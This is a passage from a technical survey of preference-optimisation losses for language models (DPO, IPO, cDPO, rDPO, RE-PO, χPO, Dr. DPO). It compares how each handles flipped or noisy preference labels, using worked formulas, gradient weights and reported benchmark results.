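| IPO | 1/(2τ) | 5 |
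| cDPO | (1/β) log[(1 − ε)/ε] | about 22 |

These targets differ more than they seem to, because h is a logarithm. Compared with the reference policy, a margin of 5 multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 150, and a margin of 22 multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. The larger margin is not absurd for long texts, since over 200 tokens it averages about 0.11 per token. But a short training run may end before cDPO's target matters.

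*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the methods in a common framework, in which DPO uses hard labels and cDPO and IPO use soft ones. The formulas support this, since when τ = β, IPO has the same target as cDPO with ε = 0.38, for any β.

**Trading β against ε.** The target depends on both coefficients, so different settings can produce the same one. All of these give a margin of about 22:

- β = 0.05 with ε = 0.25
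- β = 0.1 with ε = 0.1
- β = 0.2 with ε = 0.012

To bring cDPO's target down to IPO's 5, a developer could keep ε at 0.1 and raise β to 0.44, or keep β at 0.1 and raise ε to 0.38. Once the label is soft, β affects the final margin, as it was supposed to do through the KL penalty. But the settings behave differently during training. At h = 0 the slope of the loss is β(½ − ε), so the third setting in the list starts with a slope almost eight times that of the first.

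This trade makes experiments harder to interpret. If ε = 0.25 works best at β = 0.05, the reason may be that it sets a closer target than ε = 0.1 does, so the result does not show that a quarter of the dataset's labels are reversed. Setting ε to the true flip rate also does not make cDPO recover the true preferences, because cDPO smooths labels that the flips have already pulled towards an even split.

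Label smoothing is still a standard point of comparison. *PORT* (2026), which proposes reweighting individual tokens, lists it alongside filtering and reweighting as one of the main approaches to noisy preference pairs.

### How a wrong label pulls under a finite target

A finite target limits how far a pair can move the model, but it does not give a wrong label less gradient weight than a correct one. In the earlier worked example, with h = 5 and β = 0.1, the gradient weights under DPO were 0.38 for a correct label and 0.62 for a flipped one. With ε = 0.1, cDPO subtracts 0.1 from each, so the flipped label has 1.9 times the weight of the correct one, up from 1.6 times under DPO.

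IPO can give a flipped label even more influence than DPO does. With τ = 0.1, the correct label has reached its target and exerts no pull, while the flipped label is still 10 units from its target. IPO's pull grows in proportion to this distance, without limit, whereas DPO's weight can never exceed 1. A few strongly contradicted labels could therefore dominate a batch under IPO.

As under DPO, correct labels protect the model by counteracting false ones. If a pair had many labels and a share p of them favoured one answer, IPO would bring the margin to (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, reversing 10% of the labels on a pair where all should agree would reduce the margin from 5 to 4. With one label per pair, only correct labels on similar pairs can offset a false one, through the parameters the pairs share. If nothing in the data contradicts a false label, a model trained with IPO or cDPO will learn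 it, up to the target.

### Learning the targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues get a different target for each pair by bringing back the reward model that DPO had removed. In reward-model distillation, developers fit a reward model r to the preference data, then train the policy to match its gaps:

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh]²

Here h compares y₁ with y₂, and the target margin is the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 gives a target of 2, and a gap of 3 gives a target of 30. IPO is the special case in which all the gaps are equal. The rewards can be computed once before training, and the reward model can be larger than the policy.

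The label does not appear in this loss, and swapping the two answers leaves the loss unchanged. A false label can influence the policy only through the reward model. If similar pairs are labelled correctly, the reward model may still give the better answer in a mislabelled pair the higher score, and the policy then learns the opposite of the label. If the labels share a systematic error, the reward model will learn it and pass it to the policy.

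Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic version guards against a bad reward model by considering a set of plausible ones and judging a policy by its smallest improvement over the reference policy under any of them. They proved that the best policy by this standard is whichever of the individual reward models' optimal policies is closest to the reference policy. In practice, they distil from the reward model that the policy already fits best in each batch and add a penalty, γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference policy's answers and grows when the trained model makes any of them much less likely.

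The same penalty can be added to ordinary DPO. In a simplified analysis that treats each answer's probability as free, the resulting target is

h = (1/β) × log(β/γ − 1)

This equals cDPO's target when ε = γ/β. Penalising the policy and allowing for a wrong label therefore lead to the same margin, although they affect training differently.

Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on biased samples of the TL;DR dataset. They trained an "oracle" reward model, relabelled every pair with it, and used it as the judge. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Every label was correct by the oracle's standard, but a set in which the shorter summary usually won was misleading about what the oracle preferred overall.

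All the policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, and the researchers tuned β and τ over wide ranges. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling from an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distilling from a single reward model did best. DPO with the pessimistic penalty alone showed no advantage over the distilled versions, even though its target is also finite, so the gains must have come largely from what the reward models had learned.

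The ensemble also benefited from the researchers' knowledge that length was the problem, which led them to train its members on subsets with different length biases. During training, the policy often matched the reward model whose length bias was opposite to that of the data. When Fisch and colleagues instead built an ensemble from successive checkpoints of one reward model, they saw no gain. A developer who does not know what the errors correlate with cannot copy the successful design.

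On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, with no bias added, the differences were small. The ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons against the supervised fine-tuned model, and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, and the single distilled model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the weakness comes from the KL divergence, which penalises large departures from the reference policy too weakly. They add the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref, whereas KL uses the average of the ratio's logarithm. If an answer becomes 1,000 times more likely than under the reference policy, the ratio is 1,000 but its natural logarithm is only 6.9.

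If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply the probability of an answer with the highest reward by a factor on the order of 22,000. With the χ² term, the factor is only on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11.

Their method, χPO, needs one change to DPO's code. Wherever DPO uses log u, with u = π/π_ref, χPO uses

φ(u) = u + log u

The first part comes from the χ² penalty and the second from KL, which the derivation requires. The loss also ignores any increase in the scaled difference beyond twice the maximum reward, so each pair has a stopping point.

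Huang and colleagues built an example in which no value of β makes DPO work well. With the example's size parameter set to 10, the reference policy gives a decent answer a probability of 50%, a very good answer 5%, a bad answer 5% and another bad answer 40%. By chance, the dataset contains no comparisons involving either of the 5% answers, so a reward function that mistakes the rare bad answer for the very good one fits the data perfectly. If training learns that function with β = 0.1, DPO's formula gives the rare bad answer 94% of the probability and the decent answer 6%. χPO's formula gives the rare bad answer about 26% and the decent answer about 72%. A higher β would limit DPO's shift towards the bad answer, but it would also stop DPO from learning much when the reward function is right.

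The damage in this example comes from missing comparisons, as all the labels are correct. The theory behind χPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, the number of pairs χPO needs depends on how well the reference policy covers one good policy, whereas the number DPO needs depends on how well the reference policy covers every policy that training might reach.

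Huang and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. These are the win rates against a common baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

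At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. DPO gets worse with further training, as expected from the argument about infinite margins, and a larger β slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. χPO's main advantage here is that it tolerates a poor choice of β or stopping time. The researchers added no label noise.

**A version for corrupted labels.** Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, adapted the method to false labels by replacing its logarithmic loss with a squared one:

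[σ(z) − 1]²

IPO squares the error in the margin, which has no limit, whereas SquareχPO squares the error in a probability, so no pair can contribute a loss above 1. Here z is χPO's scaled difference between the chosen and rejected answers. At z = −5, where the model strongly contradicts the label, the logarithmic loss gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.99 and the squared loss gives it 0.013. The squared loss therefore reduces the effect of a flipped label that the model confidently contradicts, but it does the same to a correct label that the model gets badly wrong.

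Zhou and colleagues proved that, if labels flip at random with a known probability, the error of a corrected form of this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. If some share of the labels comes from an arbitrary unknown source, their bound keeps a term proportional to the square root of that share, and more data does not remove it. Both results assume that the model class contains the right policy and that the developer chooses β well.

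Their experiment is much weaker than the theory. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, reversing labels at random with about 38% probability and corrupting 10% in a separate step. When they applied the corruption first, SquareχPO won 67.0% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model and χPO won 64.2%. In the other order, the figures were 60.0% and 59.8%.

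### A fixed margin leaves the probabilities free

IPO, cDPO and distillation all set a target for h, the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, but not for either log-ratio alone. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target is 5, which it reaches if the chosen answer's log-ratio is 2.5 and the rejected answer's is −2.5. It also reaches the target if they are −10 and −15, but the chosen answer is then about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference policy. The lost probability goes to answers other than these two.

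Fisch and colleagues proved that the minima of the DPO loss include policies that put almost all their probability on answers outside the training set. In their toy model, which ignores word order, the probability moves to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. A finite target limits this shift, but the loss is the same whether the policy reaches the target by raising the chosen answer's probability or by lowering the rejected one's. To prove that distillation finds the right policy, Fisch and colleagues assume that the training pairs cover every possible answer, which avoids the problem but isn't true of any real dataset.

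Matching the labels is also a different goal from producing good answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* criticises cDPO because a policy can fit the soft labels accurately while its most probable answer has low reward.

The margin is also relative to the reference policy, so a target can be too small to correct a mistake. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO's loss can fall while the model still prefers the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one. At h = 5 the model still favours the rejected answer by 3, which makes it 20 times as likely. IPO with τ = 0.1 stops at this margin, while DPO would keep increasing it. The paper's remedy moves away from finite targets. In its simplest form, it subtracts a constant from βh inside the sigmoid, so each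 pair keeps a strong influence on training until its margin is larger. If the pair is mislabelled, this would move the model further in the wrong direction.

Penalties that act on individual answers address the objection more directly. In the four-answer example, DPO cuts the probability of the decent answer from 50% to 6%, although it is the best answer in the dataset, while χPO raises it to 72%. But Huang and colleagues proved that another such penalty, a supervised fine-tuning term added to DPO, still fails on this example. They include the pessimistic DPO of Fisch and colleagues in this approach.

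## The view that a known flip rate should be corrected for

A finite target limits the damage from false labels, but it also limits what the model can learn from correct ones. A developer who knows how often labels flip can instead change the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives such a loss for labels that flip independently, all with the same known probability ε below one half, and calls the method robust DPO, or rDPO.

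### A loss whose average ignores the flips

Take one pair. Let L₊ = −log σ(z) be its DPO loss under the true label and L₋ = −log σ(−z) its loss under the reversed label. The developer does not know whether the recorded label is true, but can compute the DPO loss for the recorded label and for its reverse. Suppose the new loss is a times the first plus b times the second. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε, so the average over flips is

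[(1 − ε)a + εb] × L₊ + [εa + (1 − ε)b] × L₋

This equals the clean loss L₊ if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), and therefore the rDPO loss:

[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2 and z = 0.5, L₊ is 0.474 and L₋ is 0.974. The rDPO loss is 0.307 if the label was not flipped and 1.141 if it was. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.474, the clean DPO loss.

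rDPO's formula resembles cDPO's but subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. The two are easy to confuse, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the version with the plus sign under rDPO's name.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO comes from the same model of flips. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The negative logarithm of this probability is the exact loss for noisy labels, and the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it. Neither loss averages to the clean DPO loss, which is the argument for rDPO. But a loss can still have its minimum in the right place without averaging to the clean loss, as the exact loss does.

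### What each loss learns from unlimited labels

Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of the labels then flip. The share of recorded labels that favour A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With unlimited labels for this pair, DPO's best scaled margin is the log-odds of that share, a formula that Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, state for any kind of label noise. These are the results for β = 0.1:

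| Loss | Labels | Preference for A that the model learns | Optimal h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | clean | 0.90 | 22.0 |
| DPO | flipped | 0.74 | 10.5 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | flipped | 0.644 | 5.9 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | flipped | 0.90 | 22.0 |
| Exact noisy loss, ε = 0.2 | flipped | 0.90 | 22.0 |

cDPO smooths a preference that the flips have already weakened, which gives 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. rDPO reverses the effect of the flips, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. In terms of odds, the factor in A's favour falls from about 3.5 billion on clean labels to about 35,000 for DPO on flipped labels and about 375 for cDPO.

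A lower β could also restore the margin, but no single β undoes the flips on every pair. DPO reaches h = 22 on the flipped labels if β is 0.048 instead of 0.1. A pair on which 60% of annotators prefer A would need β = 0.059, and one on which 99% do would need β = 0.029.

Lowering β alone may come close to matching rDPO's correction, though. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depend linearly on a few features, flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random, and compared the fitted coefficients with the true ones. rDPO reduced the average relative error from DPO's 0.632 to 0.406, but the angle between the fitted and true coefficients was 0.383 for both methods. The flips had mainly shrunk the coefficients, and rDPO mainly enlarged them again. In a linear model, a smaller β also increases all the margins by the same factor, so most of the benefit in this simulation did not require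 a second coefficient. Increasing the margins this way changes how strongly the model favours an answer relative to the reference policy, but not which answer it favours.

### A gradient that never reaches zero

The gradient weight of rDPO is

σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

This is DPO's weight plus a constant, which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.333 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. In the earlier worked example, where z is 0.5 for a correct label and −0.5 for a flipped one, the weights under DPO were 0.38 and 0.62. With ε = 0.2 they become 0.71 and 0.96. rDPO therefore gives every pair more weight than DPO does, including pairs with false labels, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out. At ε = 0.4 the weights all lie between 2 and 3, so a pair's weight depends little on how the model scores it.

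The method works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. In the example with unlimited labels, at h = 22, the labels for A pull the margin up with a total force of 0.74 × (0.1 + 0.333) = 0.32, and the labels for B pull it down with an equal force of 0.26 × (0.9 + 0.333) = 0.32. Without the constant 0.333, the forces would be 0.074 and 0.234, and the margin would shrink until it reached 10.5.

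When a pair has a single label, nothing counteracts the growth of its margin. The weight stays above ε/(1 − 2ε) at every margin, so the loss has no lower bound. With ε = 0.2, it is about −3.3 at z = 10 and about −33 at z = 100. If gradient descent could move h freely, rDPO's margin would grow in proportion to training time, whereas DPO's would grow only with the logarithm of training time. Early stopping is therefore a weaker safeguard for rDPO.

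More labels per pair help less than one might expect. When ε = 0.2, rDPO estimates the true preference for A as (share − 0.2)/0.6, where the share is the fraction of recorded labels favouring A, so the estimate reaches 1 at a share of 0.8. If the pair above had ten recorded labels, eight or more would favour A about half the time, and rDPO would then have no finite target. DPO would have no finite target only if all ten labels agreed, which happens about 5% of the time. Correcting for noise makes the estimate right on average but increases the risk of overfitting a particular sample.

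The theory avoids this problem by assumption. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suppose that the score behind each answer's probability lies between −α₀ and α₀, and that the parameter vector has a length of at most B. The margin h then stays between −4α₀ and 4α₀. Within that range the loss has a minimum, although for a single pair it lies at the edge. They also hold the number of parameters fixed while the number of pairs grows, so each parameter is eventually fitted to many labels. The earlier result that DPO has infinite margins relies on the opposite extreme, a separate parameter for every answer. A language model with billions of parameters, trained on tens of thousands of pairs, could behave more like the second case, and the rDPO loss itself does not enforce the bounds.

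### The guarantee and its cost in data

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove their clearest bound for log-linear policies, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. With high probability, the error in the learned weights is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of weights and n the number of pairs, multiplied by a constant that depends on β among other things. A second theorem turns this into a bound on how much average reward the learned policy loses compared with the best one.

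Besides the bounds on scores and weights, the result requires that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model before they flip, and that every label flips with the same known probability. The best policy must also belong to the class that the developer is training, and the reference policy's answers must vary along every feature that matters. For neural networks, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound contains a further term that does not vanish as the amount of data grows.

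To get the same bound as with clean labels, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1/0.8² = 1.56, and at ε = 0.4 it is 1/0.2² = 25. A bound that requires 20,000 clean pairs would require about 31,000 pairs at the lower flip rate and 500,000 at the higher one.

These are ratios between upper bounds, so they do not determine exactly how much data a particular task needs. For a single pair with many labels, one can calculate the increase in labels needed directly from the sampling error in the estimated log-odds. If annotators are evenly split, the factors are again 1.56 and 25. If 90% of them prefer A, the factors rise to about 2.6 and 68, because a small error in the share of labels then causes a large error in the log-odds.

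The same drawback appears in the variance of the loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded for every ε below one half, but they calculate it for a version of the loss without the division by 1 − 2ε. The training signal in that version also shrinks to zero as ε approaches one half. With the division restored, flips give the loss a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) × |z|/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.375|z| at ε = 0.1 and about 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4.

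### Choosing ε when nobody knows it

Developers rarely know the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. The two ranges barely overlap, and rDPO is sensitive to the difference. In the example with unlimited labels, where the true rate is 0.2, the optimal margin depends on the rate that the developer assumes:

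| Assumed ε | Optimal h |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 22.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.9 |
| 0.26 or more | none |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves the margin between DPO's and the correct one, but even a small overestimate can leave no finite target margin. On clean labels with a true preference of 0.9, an assumed rate of 0.1 is enough to do this. Overestimating also did harm in Luo and colleagues' simulation, where rDPO's relative error was 0.445 when no labels had flipped, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

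Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing ε by cross-validation. On Anthropic HH, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best was 0.1, judged by the share of held-out pairs on which the model favoured the answer labelled as better. Random flips in the held-out labels lower every model's score but don't change the ranking, apart from sampling error, so the comparison remains fair. But the measure depends only on the sign of h, while ε mainly affects its size, so the best-scoring value is a training setting that works rather than an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

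The flip rate ε cannot be estimated from the labels on one kind of pair alone. A recorded share of 0.74 fits a true preference of 0.9 with 20% flips, 0.8 with 10% flips, or 0.74 with no flips. Estimating ε therefore requires comparing different pairs. If a model assigns near-certain preferences to some pairs, with good reason, the rate at which labels contradict those preferences is close to ε. Estimation also requires ε to be below one half, because reversing every preference and replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

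Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) used this approach outside language modelling in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. They collected 3,504 expert judgements about which of two crystals had the better electronic band structure and fitted a reward function to them with a relative of DPO. They divided the comparisons into five parts, fitted the reward on four, froze it, and estimated the flip rate on the fifth. An estimate made on the training comparisons would be too low, because the reward function fitted them almost perfectly, including those with reversed labels.

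The estimated flip rate was about 5%, but 21% of the same judgements disagreed with a numerical score that the researchers had designed for the task. Treating the score as the truth and counting every disagreement as a flip would have set ε about four times too high. Okabe and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement arises because the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out.

### RE-PO: inferring reliability during training

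Cao and colleagues estimate reliability while the policy trains. Their method, robust enhanced policy optimization (RE-PO), treats whether each label is correct as a hidden variable and uses expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting the model. RE-PO borrows from work on crowdsourcing in which researchers inferred annotators' skill from their answers. Each annotator has a flip rate ε, and RE-PO repeats three steps for every batch of pairs.

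1. It computes the probability w that each label is correct, given the model's current prediction and the annotator's flip rate:

   w = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

2. It updates the policy on the loss −w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z), holding w fixed. This is cDPO with a separate amount of smoothing for each pair.
3. It moves each annotator's reliability, 1 − ε, part of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

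At the start of training z = 0, so w equals the annotator's assumed reliability and RE-PO coincides with cDPO. The two part company as the model forms opinions. With ε = 0.1 and a scaled margin of −2, w is 0.55; at −5 it is 0.06. The gradient weight works out as w − σ(z), and the methods compare as follows when ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1:

| h | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
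| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| −20 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| −50 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

RE-PO is the only one of the four that gives almost no weight to a label the model strongly contradicts. Its weight equals the gradient of the noisy-label loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected as biased, so RE-PO can be seen as that loss with ε estimated during training.

The weight w equals σ(z + log[(1 − ε)/ε]), where ε is the annotator's error rate as estimated by RE-PO. When ε is below one half, w exceeds σ(z), so training on a single pair always pushes the model towards the recorded label, however weakly. Cao and colleagues write that a low w flips the direction of training towards the true preference, but for a single pair the direction reverses only when ε is above one half. If the model learns the opposite of a label when ε is below one half, the cause must be other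 pairs with which that pair shares parameters.

One of the paper's examples shows how well the method can work. The prompt asks for a topic number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both answers give the right number, but the one labelled better adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, while the one labelled worse adds a short explanation. RE-PO assigned the label a w of 0.037. With ε at 0.1, the pair would have a weight of about 0.03, compared with almost 1 under DPO.

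Cao and colleagues proved that RE-PO's estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model whose predicted preferences are already exactly right and not all equal to one half. This comes close to assuming the result, since the purpose of finding the bad labels is to train such a model. RE-PO would estimate that no labels had flipped if the model had learned the flips as weaker preferences, predicting 0.74 where the truth is 0.9, or if it had memorised its training labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail with a badly misaligned starting model.

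In a controlled test, however, RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed the true values, both for one simulated annotator and for two of differing quality. The researchers used GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, and trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, RE-PO estimated high reliability for most annotators and much lower reliability for a minority, whether the starting value was 0.80 or 0.99.

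Cao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on preference data without added noise. On data built from UltraFeedback prompts, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama, while rDPO did not improve on DPO for either model. On MultiPref, the gains over DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points. RE-PO also improved the length-controlled score of three other losses on both models, although plain label smoothing scored higher in two of those six cases.

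The UltraFeedback data do not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator with a single flip rate. In that setting it cannot distinguish reliable annotators from unreliable ones, and differences in w between pairs come entirely from the policy's margins.

The gains also depend on settings that should not matter much in theory. With Mistral, an initial reliability of 0.9 gave the 35.5% above, while initial values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. How quickly the reliabilities change mattered about as much. For their main results, Cao and colleagues used the setting with the highest length-controlled score, which favours the method. Still, every setting they tried beat DPO's 28.5%.

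RE-PO did less well in an outside test by Cho and colleagues, who compared it with DPO on seven sets of prompts after one pass through UltraFeedback. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, RE-PO won more than half the comparisons on six of the seven sets. With a Qwen model of 7 billion, it did so on only one, and its win rate on the HH prompts was 36.5%.

RE-PO needs a probability of preference, which some losses, such as IPO, do not supply. Cao and colleagues construct one by passing the difference between the losses for the two orderings through a sigmoid. For IPO this gives σ(2h/τ), so with τ = 0.1 a margin h of just 0.5 gives a probability close to 1. The resulting loss is the same as RE-PO applied to DPO with β = 2/τ, so it no longer has IPO's finite target. The paper warns that the new objective can differ from the original for losses of this type. The improvement it reports for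 IPO with Llama, from 43.6% to 48.3%, is therefore not evidence that finite targets and inferred reliability work well together.

### Later estimators

Several methods from 2026 also don't need a known flip rate. Qu and colleagues start from the observation that weighting the labels can restore the clean optimum. In the example with unlimited labels, each label for A would need about 3.2 times the weight of each label for B, since 0.74 × 3.2 is roughly nine times 0.26. Because all the weights are positive, the loss has a lower limit, unlike rDPO's.

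Finding the right ratio requires knowing which answer is better. Qu and colleagues train a small network to set each pair's weight from the policy's log-ratios for the two answers. To train that network without clean labels, they translate prompts from English to Chinese and back, and favour weights that make the policy's preferences agree on the original and back-translated prompts. A policy that always preferred the longer answer would also be consistent across the two prompts, so agreement doesn't prove that the preferences are correct.

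PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, allows a label to be correct, reversed or a tie, whereas RE-PO allows only the first two. It standardises the policy's margins with a running mean and standard deviation, then converts each margin into three weights. The weights mix the ordinary DPO loss, the reversed loss, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO so that the margins can become informative. Cho and colleagues do not regard the weights as calibrated probabilities, so the method does not estimate ε in the way that RE-PO does.

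Luo and colleagues estimate each pair's reliability during training, with a penalty that keeps the estimate at exactly 1 unless the model's output clearly contradicts the label. With the setting they used for language models, the estimate stays at 1 until the pair's margin runs against the label by 0.85 standard deviations. At 2 standard deviations, it falls to about 0.66 on the first update and can fall further on later ones.

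They also measured how well such methods find false labels. They flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a set of about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. Their method flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones, so at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO was no better than chance at choosing which pairs to correct.

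Luo and colleagues proved that finding every flipped label from one label per pair requires true scaled margins of at least about log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs that is roughly 10, which corresponds to annotators who agree more than 99.99% of the time. Estimating the overall flip rate is much easier because it does not require deciding which labels were flipped.

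## The view that doubtful pairs should count for less

A developer can reduce the influence of false labels without deciding which labels are false. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model, but several methods instead give a pair less weight when the model assigns its label a low probability. These methods do not require the flip rate, though the simplest have a coefficient that sets how sharply the weight falls.

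### Dr. DPO: favouring the pairs that fit

Wu and colleagues accept that β alone does not protect DPO from wrong labels. Their remedy, Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), applies a KL ball to the dataset instead of the policy. The ball contains every reweighting of the pairs within a set distance of the observed data. Dr. DPO finds the reweighting that maximises the model's average log-likelihood, log σ(z).

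This problem has the same form as the reinforcement-learning objective behind DPO. The log-likelihood takes the place of the reward, the observed data take the place of the reference policy, and a new coefficient, β′, takes the place of β. The solution has the same form too. It multiplies each pair's share of the data by e^(log σ(z)/β′) and divides by a constant so that the shares sum to one. The resulting loss is

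−β′ × log E[exp(log σ(z)/β′)]

where E is an average over the pairs in a batch. Developers who already have code for DPO need one more line.

In the gradient, each pair keeps its DPO weight, σ(−z), and gains a factor

w = σ(z)^(1/β′) / E[σ(z)^(1/β′)]

σ(z) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so the factor is small when that probability is low. The factors average 1 over the batch.

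Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs whose log-likelihoods are −0.1 and −1.0. The model gives the first label a probability of 90% and the second only 37%, so it disagrees with the second. The table shows the factor for each pair, and the pair's pull on the model, which is the factor times σ(−z):

| β′ | Factor, first pair | Factor, second pair | Pull, first pair | Pull, second pair |
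|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| no limit (DPO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The paper gives the calculation only for β′ = 0.1, where the doubtful pair has almost no influence. At the default, β′ = 1, the doubtful pair still has 2.7 times as much influence as the other pair, compared with 6.6 times under DPO.

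Wu and colleagues' reweighting favours the distribution in the ball that the model already fits best, as the fuller derivation in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Wu and colleagues describe it as a worst case, and the method's name can suggest the same, because distributionally robust optimisation normally trains on the least favourable distribution. Methods that guard against a true worst case instead give badly fitted pairs more weight.

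### What β′ changes

As β′ grows without limit, every pair's weighting factor approaches 1 and Dr. DPO becomes DPO. As β′ approaches zero, the loss depends only on the pair in the batch that the model fits best. Between these limits, a pair influences training most when the model gives its label a probability of 1/(1 + β′). This probability is about 33% at β′ = 2, 50% at β′ = 1 and 91% at β′ = 0.1. At that last value, training mostly reinforces labels to which the model already gives high probability.

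A lower β′ also tends to make updates smaller. Wang and colleagues proved that reducing β′ lowers an upper bound on the size of the gradient. In the two-pair example, the average pull falls from 0.36 under DPO to 0.25 at β′ = 1 and 0.10 at β′ = 0.1. Lowering β′ at a fixed learning rate may therefore slow training as well as discount doubtful pairs.

**The margin that Dr. DPO aims for.** With unlimited labels for each pair, a formula from Qu and colleagues gives the best scaled margin under any weighting. It is the log-odds of the recorded preference plus the logarithm of the ratio between the weights of the two possible labels. Dr. DPO's ratio is e^(z/β′), because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z. The best margin therefore satisfies z = log-odds + z/β′, which gives

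z = log-odds × β′/(β′ − 1)

for β′ above 1. DPO would reach the same margin h if its coefficient were β × (1 − 1/β′). With β = 0.1 and β′ = 2, for example, Dr. DPO has the same optimum as DPO with β = 0.05. At β′ = 1 or below, there is no finite target, however evenly the labels are split.

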